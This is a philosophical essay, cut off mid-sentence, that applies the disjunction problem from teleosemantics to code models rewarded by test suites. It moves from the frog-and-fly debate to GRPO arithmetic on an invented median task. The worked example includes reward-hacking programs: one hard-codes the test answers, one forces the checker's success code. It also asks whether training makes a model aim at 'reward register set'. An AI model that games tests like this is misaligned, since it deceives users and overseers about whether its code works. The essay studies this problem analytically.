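# The disjunction problem for the content of code models rewarded by test suites

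## The frog, the fly and three ways content can fail to be fixed

In the philosophy of mind, the disjunction problem is the question of what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another. When two conditions nearly always occur together, a state that accompanies them could be about either one, or about the disjunction "this or that", and it is hard to find a fact that settles which. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the problem its name.

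The problem arises in practice for code models, which are language models that write computer programs. Developers train many of them by reinforcement. The model writes a program, and a second program, the checker, runs it on a test suite, a finite set of inputs with expected outputs. If the outputs match, the checker returns success and the model earns a reward. Suppose the trained model has an internal state that occurs when a program has come out well. If the state is about anything, it could be about any of five conditions: "reward register set", "checker returns success", "these tests pass", "program is correct" or "user's intent met". The first three are proximal, which means close to the training signal. The last two are distal, and they are the ones that people outside the training process care about. During training all five mostly occur together.

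Philosophers studied this problem in a much simpler system, a frog that catches flies, and most of the concepts needed for code models come from that work.

### How a state can be wrong

A belief that today is sunny is true if today is sunny. If the same state were instead a belief that today is hot, its truth would depend on the temperature. The content of a state is what the state is about. It sets the condition under which the state is accurate, and whether that condition is met depends on the world. Desires also have content, but they are satisfied or unsatisfied rather than true or false.

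Many philosophers hold that a state that could never be inaccurate would not represent anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates why this requirement is hard to meet with the simplest theory, the crude causal theory. On this theory, a state represents cats if and only if cats, and nothing else, cause it. If Joan sees a small fox in bad light and comes to believe that there is a cat, we would ordinarily call her belief mistaken. But because a small fox caused the state, the crude causal theory implies that its content was "a cat or a small fox" all along, which makes her belief true. Any other apparent error would likewise count as a truth about a wider category.

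Error is the most obvious source of trouble for the crude theory, but the trouble also arises without it. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, by the philosopher Karen Neander, gives an example in which Mick talks about a childhood dog and this reminds Scott of a childhood cat. Scott's thought is about the cat, but talk about a dog caused it, so the crude theory gives it the content "cats or talk of pet dogs".

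Whether a state has any content is a separate question from which content it has. The disjunction problem is about which.

### Selection as the standard

A theory of content has to explain what makes Joan's fox-caused belief a mistake. If it is meant to explain content from the ground up, it can't appeal to anyone's view of what the belief is for, because views already have content. Teleosemantic theories base the standard of correctness on function, meaning what a state, or the system that makes or uses it, was selected to do.

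Biologists use "function" in a way that allows for failure. A person's pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even if damage has left it unable to secrete any. The usual explanation is historical. On Neander's 1991 definition, a trait's function is whatever earlier traits of that type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and led natural selection to favour the genes behind the trait. This is the trait's selected function. The heart's selected function is pumping blood rather than thumping, because thumping played no part in why hearts were selected.

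The history has to be one of selection, because an effect can help keep its cause in place without being its function. Larry Wright, who gave the first developed philosophical account of this kind, proposed roughly that Z is the function of X when X results in Z and X is there because it results in Z. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy text reports an awkward case for this account, which Wright conceded. A man grips a pole, the grip lets electricity run through him, and the electricity stops him from letting go. The grip is there because it conducts electricity, but conducting electricity is plainly not its function.

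None of this carries an "ought" in the moral sense. To call a heart defective is to compare it with what past hearts did.

The selection that gives a state its function need not be evolutionary. Fred Dretske allowed functions that arise when conditioning recruits a state for a job, and David Papineau allowed ones that arise from learning. Justin Garson has gone further and argued that a function can arise when some items last and others do not, even if nothing gets copied. These extensions are controversial in their details, but they make teleosemantics applicable to a code model, which has a training history but no ancestors in the ordinary sense.

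A basic version of the theory needs only two more steps, which Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, sets out with unusual clarity. Begin with a teleological norm: a thing is under a norm to F just when its ancestors' doing F is part of the explanation of why the lineage lasted and spread. Then a state R has the content p if and only if:

1. R is under a teleological norm to occur only if p.
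2. That norm pairs each state in R's family with a condition of its own.

A family here is the set of contrasting states that one mechanism can produce, such as one state for each place where a fly might be. Without the second clause, "there is oxygen" would count as content, because ancestral frogs needed oxygen whenever they caught anything. The clause excludes it because they needed oxygen equally for every state in the family, so it is not the special content of any one state.

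### The frog

The leopard frog, *Rana pipiens*, shoots out its tongue at small dark things that move across its visual field at the right speed and distance. Some inner state connects the seeing to the snapping. In the places where frogs evolved, the small dark moving things were often flies, and the flies were food. (Frogs eat other things as well, but the literature mostly pretends otherwise, and the pretence does no harm.)

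"There is a fly at that spot" passes the two-clause rule as the content of the frog's inner state. When the state occurred in ancestral frogs while a fly was at that spot, it helped them catch the fly, and this helps to explain why the mechanism still exists. An air-gun pellet also triggers the state, but "there is a pellet at that spot" fails the rule because swallowing pellets never helped any frog. This improves on the crude causal theory, under which pellets would have entered the content the first time one triggered a snap.

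But "there is a small dark moving thing" passes too, because ancestral frogs caught flies by responding to small dark moving things. And "there is frog food" passes, because catching flies helped frogs only because flies nourish them. Bergman concludes that the basic rule excludes some silly contents but leaves several sensible ones.

The candidates differ in which snaps they make into mistakes.

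| What the frog snaps at | "Small dark moving thing" | "Fly" | "Frog food" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary fly | accurate | accurate | accurate |
| An edible insect that is not a fly | accurate | error | accurate |
| A fly with no nutritional value | accurate | accurate | error |
| A pellet | accurate | error | error |
| An experimenter's hand (frog with brain damage) | error | error | error |

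In every row but the last, the frog is healthy and does the same thing. Counting its mistakes can't settle the content, because the count depends on what the content is. The last row describes a real phenomenon. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a region deep in the brain, try to catch all sorts of unsuitable objects, including their own limbs. This matters because some early writers assumed that the frog could make errors only if the content was "fly" or "frog food". These frogs show that it can be wrong even if the content is only "small dark moving thing".

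Writers on the frog have conflated at least three different reasons why the basic rule fails to fix content, and answering one can leave the others unanswered.

### Properties that always occur together

Fodor's argument supposes, for simplicity, that in the frog's environment all flies are small dark moving things and all small dark moving things are flies. If snapping at flies was good for frogs, snapping at small dark moving things was exactly as good, because these were the same snaps. More generally, if a response is beneficial in the presence of F, and F and G always occur together, the response is also beneficial in the presence of G. *Seeing Past Causes* (Collier 2018) quotes Fodor's line that Darwin cares how many flies a frog eats, but "not what description you eat them under". A theorist can choose to describe the frog's mechanism as a fly detector, but then the content comes from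 the theorist's choice of words, when the plan was to find it in nature.

The standard reply uses a distinction that the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober drew in 1984, between selection *of* a trait and selection *for* it. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober 2008) defines both terms. There is selection of a trait when individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, which requires only a correlation between the trait and fitness. There is selection for a trait when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better. Hearts pump and also make a thumping sound, so there is selection of both traits, but there is selection for pumping only, because the sound does not help animals survive or reproduce.

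Sober illustrates the distinction between "selection of" and "selection for" with a child's sorting toy. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) describes a version with three levels separated by two perforated layers, the upper of which has bigger holes. The small balls are all red, the medium ones blue and the large ones yellow. When a child shakes the toy, the red balls end up at the bottom. Every ball there is both small and red, so there has been selection of both properties. But there has been selection for smallness only, because a small green ball would also have dropped to the bottom, and a large red one would have stayed at the top.

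Fodor eventually attacked the distinction itself. In *What Darwin Got Wrong*, he and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that when two traits occur in exactly the same organisms, there cannot be selection for one but not the other. Selection could separate them only if nature had a mind to do the choosing or there were laws about which traits get selected for, and they held that there is neither. They did not reject causal reasoning in general. They agreed that if whisky with ice makes someone tipsy, it is easy to find out which ingredient did it by trying each without the other. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies that "selection for" is a causal notion like any other and that biologists test it in the same way. They can muffle a heart while it keeps pumping, or stop the pumping but keep the sound. They can also knock out each of two genes that always occur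 together, and then both. Selection doesn't need a mind for this to work, because the experiment only reveals a causal fact that was already there. Fodor had also granted that the sorting toy's mechanism makes it a sorter by shape and not by colour, and Sober asks why mechanisms in nature could not do the same. It is hard to see how Fodor can accept the causal claims about the whisky and the toy but reject the same kind of claim about hearts.

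This distinction answers a good part of Fodor's original argument. Collier uses the example of toads, which have brain cells that respond to worm-shaped moving objects and trigger prey-catching. Suppose that everything worm-shaped in the toad's past was brown. The cells would have fired in the presence of brown things just as reliably as in the presence of worm-shaped ones. But the colour was incidental, because toads would have ended up with the same circuit if their prey had been worm-shaped and green, and would have needed a different one if it had been brown and round. In *Darwin and Disjunction*, Shapiro (1992) reaches a similar result from ecology, arguing that a state counts as the solution to a selection problem only under certain descriptions, and that the generalisations of foraging theory depend on getting those descriptions right.

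Fodor raised one of the cases that remain. Anything with three straight sides has three angles, and vice versa, in every possible world, so no experiment could separate the two properties. Yet people can think of a figure as three-sided without thinking of it as three-angled. Neander replies, in the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy text, that if two properties differ in what they can cause, they can play different parts in a history of selection, however regularly they occur together, as with having a heart and having a kidney. If they don't differ in what they can cause, then on one respectable view of properties they are a single property with two names, and a theory of what states refer to has nothing left to separate. Anyone who rejects that view will think this reply is incomplete.

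The frog's content is also harder to fix than the toad's. Brownness did not help toads, but frogs benefited greatly from flies being small, dark and moving, as well as from their being nutritious.

### Why the fly and not the light

Light travels from the fly to the frog's eye and excites the retina, and signals from the retina produce the inner state. If the state correlates with flies, it correlates at least as closely with certain patterns of light and retinal activity. The distality problem is to explain why the state is about the fly rather than the light or the retinal activity. It differs from Fodor's problem because "fly" and "small dark moving thing" describe the same object, whereas the fly and the light are separate items at different points on one causal chain.

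Dretske uses the example of some ocean bacteria that cannot live with much oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which line up with the local magnetic field and so steer them down towards the oxygen-poor sediment. A bar magnet held near the bacteria will make them swim up to their deaths. If the magnetosome's function is to indicate the direction of safe water, it has misrepresented that direction. But its function could equally well be to indicate magnetic north at that spot, which it did perfectly. The bacterium has no other way to detect low oxygen, so any selection for indicating low oxygen was also selection for indicating the field. Sober's distinction does not help here, because indicating the field was the means of indicating low oxygen, not a side effect.

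Adding a second sense does not help much either. If the bacteria also had light sensors and could find deep water by its darkness, the inner state could have the function of indicating "magnetic north or reduced light". Dretske argues that adding routes to the distal thing lengthens the disjunction of proximal things, but the disjunction is still a candidate for the state's content.

Someone who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object at a distance, not a stream of light or a pattern of firing in the retina. Otherwise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, walking over to sit on it would make no sense. So even if magnetosomes in bacteria represent nothing, some states do have distal content, and a theory of content has to explain how they get it.

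### A whole chain of effects

Neander identified another source of trouble in 1995, and it would remain even if Fodor's simplification were dropped and the distality problem solved. Selection often favours a trait for a long series of effects, each of which brings about the next. Her example is a gene in a population of antelope:

1. The gene changes the shape of the animals' haemoglobin.
2. The new haemoglobin takes up more oxygen.
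3. With more oxygen the antelope can move to higher ground.
4. On higher ground they reach richer pasture in summer.
5. Better grazing improves their nutrition, their resistance to disease, their vigour in escaping predators and their attractiveness to mates.
6. They survive longer and leave more young.

On the historical account, the function of the altered haemoglobin is whatever past instances did that was useful and led selection to favour them. That covers everything from the second step to the sixth. None of these effects is a mere side effect, like the thumping of the heart, because if any of them had been missing, the gene would not have spread, or not by this route.

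The frog's detector has a causal history with the same structure. It responded to small dark moving things, which helped the frog catch them, get food, and so survive and breed. The things' appearance and their food value both contributed causally to this success, but the two need not always occur together. If half of the small dark moving things in the pond were specks of dirt, and many nutritious things were large and pale, the causal chain would be the same, and it would still be unclear which link determines the detector's content.

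Many defenders of teleosemantics have nonetheless tried to use Sober's distinction to show that the frog's detector was selected for detecting flies. They argue that if small dark moving things had been pellets, frogs would not have evolved a detector for them, whereas if flies had looked different, frogs would have evolved a detector for whatever flies looked like. Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths pointed out in 1995 that the same reasoning also rules out "fly" as the content. If flies had not been nutritious, frogs would have evolved to catch something that was, so the content should be "food". If food had not improved fitness, frogs would have evolved to catch something that did, so the content should be "fitness-enhancing thing". The same steps apply to every state that selection has shaped, so all such states would have this same content.

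Goode and Griffiths thought the argument mistakenly compares properties at different levels of explanation, like asking whether a machine that picks out red balls selects for red or for coloured. Artiga thinks the comparison makes sense because the properties are separate. A bear's coat can be warm without improving the bear's fitness, and a small dark moving thing can fail to be food, whereas nothing can be red without being coloured. Artiga objects instead that the argument changes too much. With the toy, one changes a ball's colour, leaves everything else alone, and sees whether the ball still reaches the bottom. But if one changes only the flies' look or their food value, the frogs starve. The argument reaches its conclusion only by redesigning the frog as well, so it no longer applies Sober's test.

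Artiga adds that the redesigned frogs would give strange results. Suppose a certain protein makes flies nutritious. If flies had lacked it, frogs might have switched to other animals that carry it. But if those animals were all too fast or too poisonous, it might have been easier to go on eating flies and digest something else in them. The content of the state in actual frogs would then depend, implausibly, on how hard it is to catch animals that frogs never chase.

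Sober's distinction separates the causes of selection from things that merely accompanied them. Here every candidate was a cause, so the distinction rules none of them out.

### The in-order-to hierarchy

The surviving candidates form an in-order-to hierarchy, in which each is a means to the next. Frogs track small dark moving things in order to track flies, and track flies in order to track food. Neander calls the contents near the bottom low and those near the top high. Low contents are closer to the features that trigger the state, and high contents are closer to whatever made the resulting behaviour useful. Bergman notes that the link between a lower and a higher candidate may be causal or statistical, or may exist because the higher condition cannot hold without the lower one. In each case, the higher condition is more likely given the lower one: P(high | low) > P(high).

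According to Manolo Martínez, low content maximises the probability that the state is true, given that it occurs, while high content maximises the fitness to be expected from a true state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frog's state occurs 100 times, that 95 of these are in the presence of something small, dark and moving, and that 60 of those 95 things are food. If the content is "small dark moving thing", the frog is right 95 times and can expect about 0.63 of a meal each time it is right. If the content is "frog food", it is right only 60 times but gets a whole meal each time. The frog eats 60 meals either way. The choice of content changes how we divide its successes and failures but not how much it eats, which is perhaps why it is so hard to determine the content from the frog's feeding history.

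The basic two-clause rule does not settle which level of content is right. Neander herself argues for low content, because she thinks a visual system cannot have been selected to respond to a nutritional value it cannot detect. Ruth Millikan argues for high content, because she thinks content depends on the condition needed by the state's consumer, the system that uses the state to guide its behaviour. Bergman thinks that for simple creatures like the frog there is no fact about which level is right.

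### Indicative and directive states

The discussion so far has treated the frog's state as a kind of report, which can be true or false. States with this kind of content, such as beliefs and perceptions, are called indicative. Directive states, such as desires and intentions, represent what is to be brought about, and their content can be satisfied or unsatisfied. The frog's state may well be both indicative and directive, since it registers something at a certain spot and also sends the tongue there. Millikan calls such states "pushmi-pullyu" representations.

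The hierarchy also appears on the directive side, where the verdicts differ. Suppose the frog snaps at a pellet and catches it. The frog has achieved its aim if that was to catch the small dark moving thing, but not if it was to get food, even though its eye and tongue worked as they should.

Neander's chain of effects also applies more directly to aims than to reports. On Papineau's theory, as the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy text presents it, the content of a desire is the effect that past selection favoured it for producing. But selection favours a desire because of a series of effects. It may have favoured the desire for sex because sex led to babies, or to bonding between parents. The theory could then count the desire for sex as a desire for babies, though most people who have had that desire would say it isn't one.

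Papineau also derives the content of beliefs from the content of desires. If someone who wants food goes to the fridge, the belief behind the trip is that there is food in the fridge, because that must be true for the trip to satisfy the desire. On such a theory, any doubt about how high up the hierarchy the desire sits also applies to the belief that works with it. A code model could have states of either kind. One might register whether "program is correct" holds, and another might steer the model's writing towards making it hold. For both states, "these tests pass" is a rival candidate for the content.

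## What training on test results selects for

Unlike biologists, who have to reconstruct the history that shaped the frog, engineers wrote the procedure that trains a code model and can trace each step from the task to the change in the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. So for each of the five candidates, we can ask whether it affected what the training kept.

### The training loop

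One round of training has six steps.

1. The training software picks a task, which has a written request and a test suite.
2. The model writes several programs for the task. Its choice of words is partly random, so the programs differ.
3. A checker runs each program on the tests.
4. The checker returns a verdict of success or failure for each program.
5. The training software turns each verdict into a number, the reward, and stores it. The place where it stores the number is the reward register.
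6. A learning algorithm adjusts the weights, so that the model becomes more likely to write programs like the ones with high rewards and less likely to write programs like the ones with low rewards.

When the model works as an agent, the second step can be long. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes it for SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from public code repositories. The model runs commands in a sandbox without internet access, reading each output before issuing the next command. It edits files and runs tests this way until it submits a fix. The reward is 1 if the suite passes a final run and 0 otherwise.

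Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, write down the goal of such training. Leaving out the model's intermediate reasoning, it is to choose the weights θ that maximise

E[r(x, y)],

where x is a randomly chosen task, y is what a model with weights θ writes in response, and r(x, y) is the reward. In their basic version the reward is 1 if y equals a known right answer and 0 otherwise, and they describe the goal as maximising expected correctness. They note that unit tests can replace this comparison when the task is to write code. But with that replacement r(x, y) is 1 whenever y passes, so the training maximises the expected rate of passing, which is the same thing only if there are no false passes.

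A common choice for the last step is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares each program only with the other programs that the model wrote for the same task. The comparison gives program i an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

Training makes the model more likely to write a program that has a positive advantage and less likely to write one that has a negative advantage. When rewards are all 1 or 0 and k out of G programs pass, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(k(G − k))/G, as Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*.

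### Four programs for one task

An invented example makes the arithmetic concrete. The request is "return the median of a list". The user has a list of temperature readings with gaps in it and wants the program to skip the missing readings, but did not say so. The specification is the ordinary definition of the median, which covers every non-empty list of numbers: sort the list and take the middle value, or the mean of the two middle values if the length is even. All four tests use lists of odd length:

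- [4] should give 4
- [3, 1, 8] should give 3
- [9, 2, 2] should give 2
- [10, 1, 7, 3, 4] should give 4

The model writes eight programs, of four types.

- **A** follows the definition and is right on every list of numbers. It stops with an error if a reading is missing.
- **B** sorts the list and always returns a single value from it, so it is wrong on even-length lists. For [1, 2, 3, 10] it returns 3, when the median is 2.5.
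- **C** contains the four test lists with their answers and returns 0 for anything else. (The model could read the tests in this case.)
- **D** returns the mean. It passes the first test and fails the other three, which earns it nothing.

The group has two copies of A, three of B, one of C and two of D. Six of the eight programs pass, so the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(6 × 2)/8, or about 0.43. Each copy of A, B and C gets an advantage of 0.25/0.43 = +0.58. Each copy of D gets −0.75/0.43 = −1.73.

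Whether a program counts as a success depends on which candidate one uses as the standard.

| Program | Copies | "Reward register set" | "Checker returns success" | "These tests pass" | "Program is correct" | "User's intent met" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| B | 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| C | 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| D | 2 | no | no | no | no | no |
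| Successes | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The training gives the same advantage to a correct program, a buggy one and a list of stored answers. If one copy of A had also skipped missing readings, it would have done what the user intended and still received +0.58.

Bay and Yearick prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the update equals the standard deviation of the rewards multiplied by the difference between two averages. The first is the average direction that makes the passing programs more likely, and the second, which is subtracted, is the same average for the failing programs. Each passing program counts once in its average, so B supplies half of the push towards the passing programs, A a third and C a sixth. B gets the most only because the model already wrote it most often.

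The same result implies that the model learns nothing from a group in which every program passes or every program fails. Suppose the model had written four copies of A and four of B. All eight would pass, so every advantage would be zero and the weights would not change, even though only half of the programs were correct. If each program has a 75% chance of passing, about one in ten groups of eight will all pass or all fail. Bay and Yearick make the general point that GRPO "does not decide truth by itself".

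### How developers build coding rewards in 2026

Four odd-length lists make a poor test suite, and developers now take much more care. Which of the programs A to D would their measures catch?

*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li et al., 2026) makes training tasks by removing a working feature from an existing codebase and asking the model to write it again. Each test suite runs in six fresh containers, and it must fail in the two where the feature is missing and pass in the four where the original code is restored. The tests stay out of the model's environment until grading, which would prevent C, since the model cannot copy answers it has never seen. A coding agent then attempts each task four times, and a reviewing agent looks for wrong programs that pass and correct programs that fail. If the reviewer noticed B's bug, the median task would be left out of the training set. *CodeMidas* also discards tasks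 that a strong model always passes or always fails. Training uses 32 attempts per task and a reward of 1 or 0.

In the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), an AI judge first filters out tasks with unclear requests or tests that do not match the request. During training, a monitor then checks the record of the model's commands and lowers the reward if, for example, the model looked up the original fix. Two identical programs can therefore earn different rewards if the model produced them in different ways.

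Some developers reward qualities other than passing the tests. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the reward for its coding model reflects correctness, brevity and good engineering practice, with extra terms for things like coding style and a penalty for leaving its own to-do lists unfinished. Cursor does not divide by the standard deviation, because doing so would hugely magnify small differences in groups where all the programs are equally correct. In the median example, if all eight programs passed and one earned 1.01 for being slightly shorter while the rest earned 1.00, dividing by the standard deviation would give the shorter one an advantage of +2.65, more than four times what A earned for being right.

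Replacing the tests with a proof would be the most effective measure against B. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), the reward comes from a formal verifier, a program that checks a mathematical proof that the code meets a specification, which stays frozen while the model works. B could not earn full reward, because no sound proof could show that it handles even-length lists. The score still comes from the environment's record of the verifier's result, not from the model's claim that its program verifies. A would pass verification but still stop with an error at the first missing reading, because the specification doesn't cover missing readings.

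### How the candidates depend on one another

The five candidates can be ordered from correctness to the reward, but only part of that sequence is a causal chain.

If the tests are sound, meaning the specification requires each expected output, then correctness entails passing. A correct program gives the required output on every allowed input, and the test inputs are among these. A program can pass the tests without being correct, as B and C show.

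In practice, test suites are often unsound. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit in which OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench tasks that models kept failing. It found that 59.4% had faults in the tests or the task description that could cause correct programs to fail. The rate for all tasks is probably lower, because these tasks were already under suspicion. For their own benchmark, Ding and colleagues matched each test assertion to a written specification, but an AI judge still blamed the task for at least one failure in 29 out of 744 attempts. In the median example, a careless author who always took the lower of the two middle values might add a fifth test that expected 2 for [1, 2, 3, 10], and A would fail it by correctly returning 2.5.

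The next two links are causal, so either can fail. Passing the tests causes the checker to return success, and the checker's verdict causes the training software to set the reward register. A program might end the checker's process early with the exit code for success, in which case "checker returns success" holds although no test has passed. A fault in the training software could also store a 1 in the register after a verdict of failure.

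"User's intent met" has neither kind of link to the others. The user's wish to skip missing readings entailed nothing about the tests, and it caused nothing in the training because it stayed in the user's head. Intent affects training only through what people write down, such as requests, specifications and tests. *The Verification Horizon* describes how much of that intent can be lost when developers turn a past change to a codebase into a training task. What the change was meant to do may depend on conversations and project conventions that the task description leaves out.

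### Correctness matters only through passing

In the example, correct programs did better than incorrect ones. All of the correct programs earned a reward, compared with four out of six of the incorrect ones:

P(reward | correct) = 1, but P(reward | incorrect) = 0.67.

Among the programs that passed, the difference disappears:

P(reward | pass, correct) = P(reward | pass, incorrect) = 1.

Knowing that a program is incorrect does not settle whether it earned a reward, since the incorrect programs always earned one if they passed and never did if they failed. In the terminology of philosophers of science, passing *screens off* correctness from reward. This means that once we know whether a program passed, also knowing whether it is correct does not help us predict its reward.

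The pattern doesn't depend on the numbers in this group. When the reward is a function of the test results alone, correctness can affect it only by affecting those results. With a richer reward, such as Cursor's, the test results are only one of the inputs, and correctness can affect the reward only by affecting at least one of them. A score for style might happen to favour correct programs, and then correctness would affect the reward through both the test results and the style score.

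This suggests an argument against "program is correct" as the content of a state in the model. Correctness affected selection only through passing the tests, so if content depends on selection, the content should be "these tests pass". This argument is not taken from a published source, but *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training affects an AI's motives, makes a closely related point. It considers a coding agent whose reward depends partly on the number of tests passed. An agent motivated to pass only the correct tests would get less reward than one that also passed the erroneous tests.

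### Why the argument proves too much

The same reasoning applies to passing and to the verdict. A program that ends the checker's process early and makes it return success gets the same reward as a program that passes every test, so the verdict screens off passing. If a fault in the training software stored a 1 in the register after a verdict of failure, the learning algorithm would treat the program as a success, so the register screens off the verdict.

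Even the register matters only because of what the learning algorithm does with it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* distinguishes the reward that the algorithm uses from a copy in the log files, and points out that raising only the copy gives an AI no selection advantage. A reward of 1 also leaves the weights unchanged if every other attempt in the group earned 1. So the change in the weights screens off the register, and by the same reasoning the content of every state that the training shaped should be something like "the weights are about to change in favour of this".

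The essay allows for an AI that seeks its own selection, but only as one of several possible outcomes of training. The screening-off argument would make selection the content in every case.

Food helps a frog survive and breed, which leads to the copying of its genes. If screening off determined content, the state that makes the frog snap would therefore be about gene replication. Nobody thinks it is. The closest claim in biology comes from Richard Dawkins, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, expects the living world to be full of adaptations "for" the preservation of genes that can pass down the generations. That is a claim about what adaptations are good for, and it doesn't imply that a frog's brain represents genes.

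The argument wrongly treats a cause's closeness to selection as a reason to count it as the content. In any causal chain, later causes tend to screen off earlier ones. If a finger presses a switch and the switch turns on a lamp, then once we know the switch's position, knowing about the finger doesn't help us predict whether the lamp is on. It doesn't follow that the switch explains the light better than the finger does. The philosopher of biology Robert Brandon used screening off to argue that selection acts directly on an organism's body and behaviour and only indirectly on its genes. He also suggested that events explain an outcome better than the events they screen off. Sober examined these proposals critically in *Screening-Off and the Units of Selection* (1992). One difficulty is that bodies come after genes in the causal order, so they would screen off genes from reproduction whichever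 level selection acted on.

### What remains of the argument

The step from correctness to passing can survive this objection because it compares a stronger and a weaker property of the same program, rather than two points on a causal chain. A correct program must be right on the four test lists and on every other list, but only the test lists affected the reward. If someone repaired B so that it handled even-length lists, its reward would stay the same. By the test that Sober applied to the sorting toy, this one task selected *for* being right on the test lists, and being right on the others was incidental, like the colour of the balls.

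But training selects ways of writing programs, rather than individual programs, over thousands of tasks. Suppose one habit is to handle every case, as A does, and another is to neglect the unusual cases, as B does. Suppose also that only one suite in ten includes an unusual case, that the tests are hidden, and that the model writes four programs of each kind for every task. On nine suites out of ten, all eight programs pass and the weights don't change. On the tenth, the careful programs get an advantage of +1 and the careless ones −1. These updates are rare, but they always favour the careful habit, and the model has no advance information about which suite it will face. Handling every case is then a means of passing, which helps to explain why the habit spread.

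If the reward includes a small bonus for brevity and B is shorter than A, the nine silent suites will favour B and so select against the careful habit. Whether correctness was selected for is therefore partly an empirical question, which depends on the tests, the other parts of the reward and how well the model can predict what the tests will contain. Where correctness was selected for, "program is correct" and "these tests pass" are both real causes of what the training kept, and Sober's distinction cannot be used to choose between them, just as it could not be used to choose between "small dark moving thing" and "frog food".

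### Selection acts at the reward

The comparison with the frog fails in one important respect. If a theorist looks further along the causal chain, towards what selection favoured, the content of the frog's state changes from "small dark moving thing" to "frog food", which most people find a sensible thing for the state to be about.

In training, a correct program passes the tests, the checker returns success, the software sets the reward register, and the weights change. The steps closer to selection are further from the program and take place in the training software. The candidate closest to selection is "reward register set", which the designers care about least. They want a 1 in the register only because they take it as a sign that the program is good.

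The in-order-to hierarchy is awkward for code models. In terms of selection, the model writes correct programs in order to pass tests, and passes tests in order to get the reward register set. That makes "reward register set" a high content, as food is for the frog, with "program is correct" below it and "user's intent met" nowhere in the hierarchy. A philosopher who favours high content for the frog because it is closer to what selection rewarded would have to accept "reward register set" for the model, unless some further principle justifies stopping lower in the hierarchy.

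Some existing applications of teleosemantics to language models also suggest that function depends on the training signal. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) proposes that the function of a particular configuration of weights is determined by its role in minimising the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For a model trained on tests, the counterpart would be the configuration's role in raising the reward, so any appeal to correctness would need an extra argument.

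Selection also acts outside the reward, because developers evaluate a model before they release it and may retrain or abandon it if they dislike what they find. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* counts this as selection and concludes that a model which strictly pursues reward may do worse overall than one that also satisfies the developers' other checks. The selection history therefore does reflect what developers care about, but only as far as their checks can detect it. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the original account left out how an AI's own reflection and deliberation affect its motives, and that these might turn out to be the main cause of those motives.

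### Williams on next-word prediction

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams (2025) examines a closely parallel case by asking whether a language model that has only processed text could represent anything besides text. The answer depends partly on the model's task, because the task determines what counts as success. When a model completes "the capital of Poland is", its task could be to name the capital or to produce the most probable next word.

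To decide between these, Williams follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that a system's successes are the kinds of outcome that stabilised its behaviour in the past. Both natural selection and learning from feedback can stabilise behaviour.

Language models first learn by predicting the next word in a large body of text, a stage known as pre-training. The feedback depends on which word came next. Probable continuations are often true, but if the most probable one were false, its falsehood would not affect the feedback. Williams concludes that a model with only this training has the task of producing probable words. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it, the model would still answer "Warsaw", and that answer would still succeed at the model's task.

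Williams's reasoning applies to training on tests with little change. Correct programs usually pass, just as true sentences are often probable. But when a program passes and is wrong, as B is, a procedure based only on test results doesn't detect the error. By this standard, the model's task is to write programs that pass, so B is a success.

Williams reaches a different conclusion about models further trained on human feedback. Human reviewers compare answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. Williams argues that, since people understand what the answers mean, this training selects against bad answers *because of* what is wrong with them, and truth can become part of the model's task.

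The screening-off argument would undermine this contrast between reviewers and test suites. A reviewer who believes a false answer prefers it as much as a true one, so the reviewer's preference screens off truth from reward, just as passing the tests screens off correctness. If Williams is right that truth can matter through a reviewer, then correctness can in principle matter through a test suite.

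On Williams's approach, the two cases differ in whether the feedback would have changed if the answer had been wrong, which is a matter of degree. The four odd-length tests would have detected D's mistake but not B's. One even-length test would have detected B's as well, and a formal verifier would detect any departure from the specification. More thorough checking therefore strengthens the case for "program is correct" as the model's task. But more thorough checking against the same specification does not help the user with gaps in the temperature readings. A program that crashes on a missing reading will keep earning full reward until someone adds a requirement to handle missing readings to the specification.

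## Content as what a state responds to

Reward comes last in the training of a code model, so a theory that fixes content by what selection rewarded tends to assign states the content "reward register set". Some teleosemantic theories hold instead that a state is about the kind of thing that selection shaped it to respond to. The reward comes after the state, so it is not one of the causes the state responds to.

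### Neander's two conditions

Neander's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, covers the states that sensory and perceptual systems produce. To respond to something, in her sense, is to be caused by it to do something else. Millikan and Papineau had argued that functions are selected effects, so a state's functions could concern only its effects and never its causes. Neander replies that selection can favour a disposition such as being caused by red things as easily as any other disposition.

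Suppose that a system S produces a state R, and that a causal chain leads from C to R through some nearer item N, as light leads from the fly to the frog's eye. R has the content "C is present", rather than "N is present", if:

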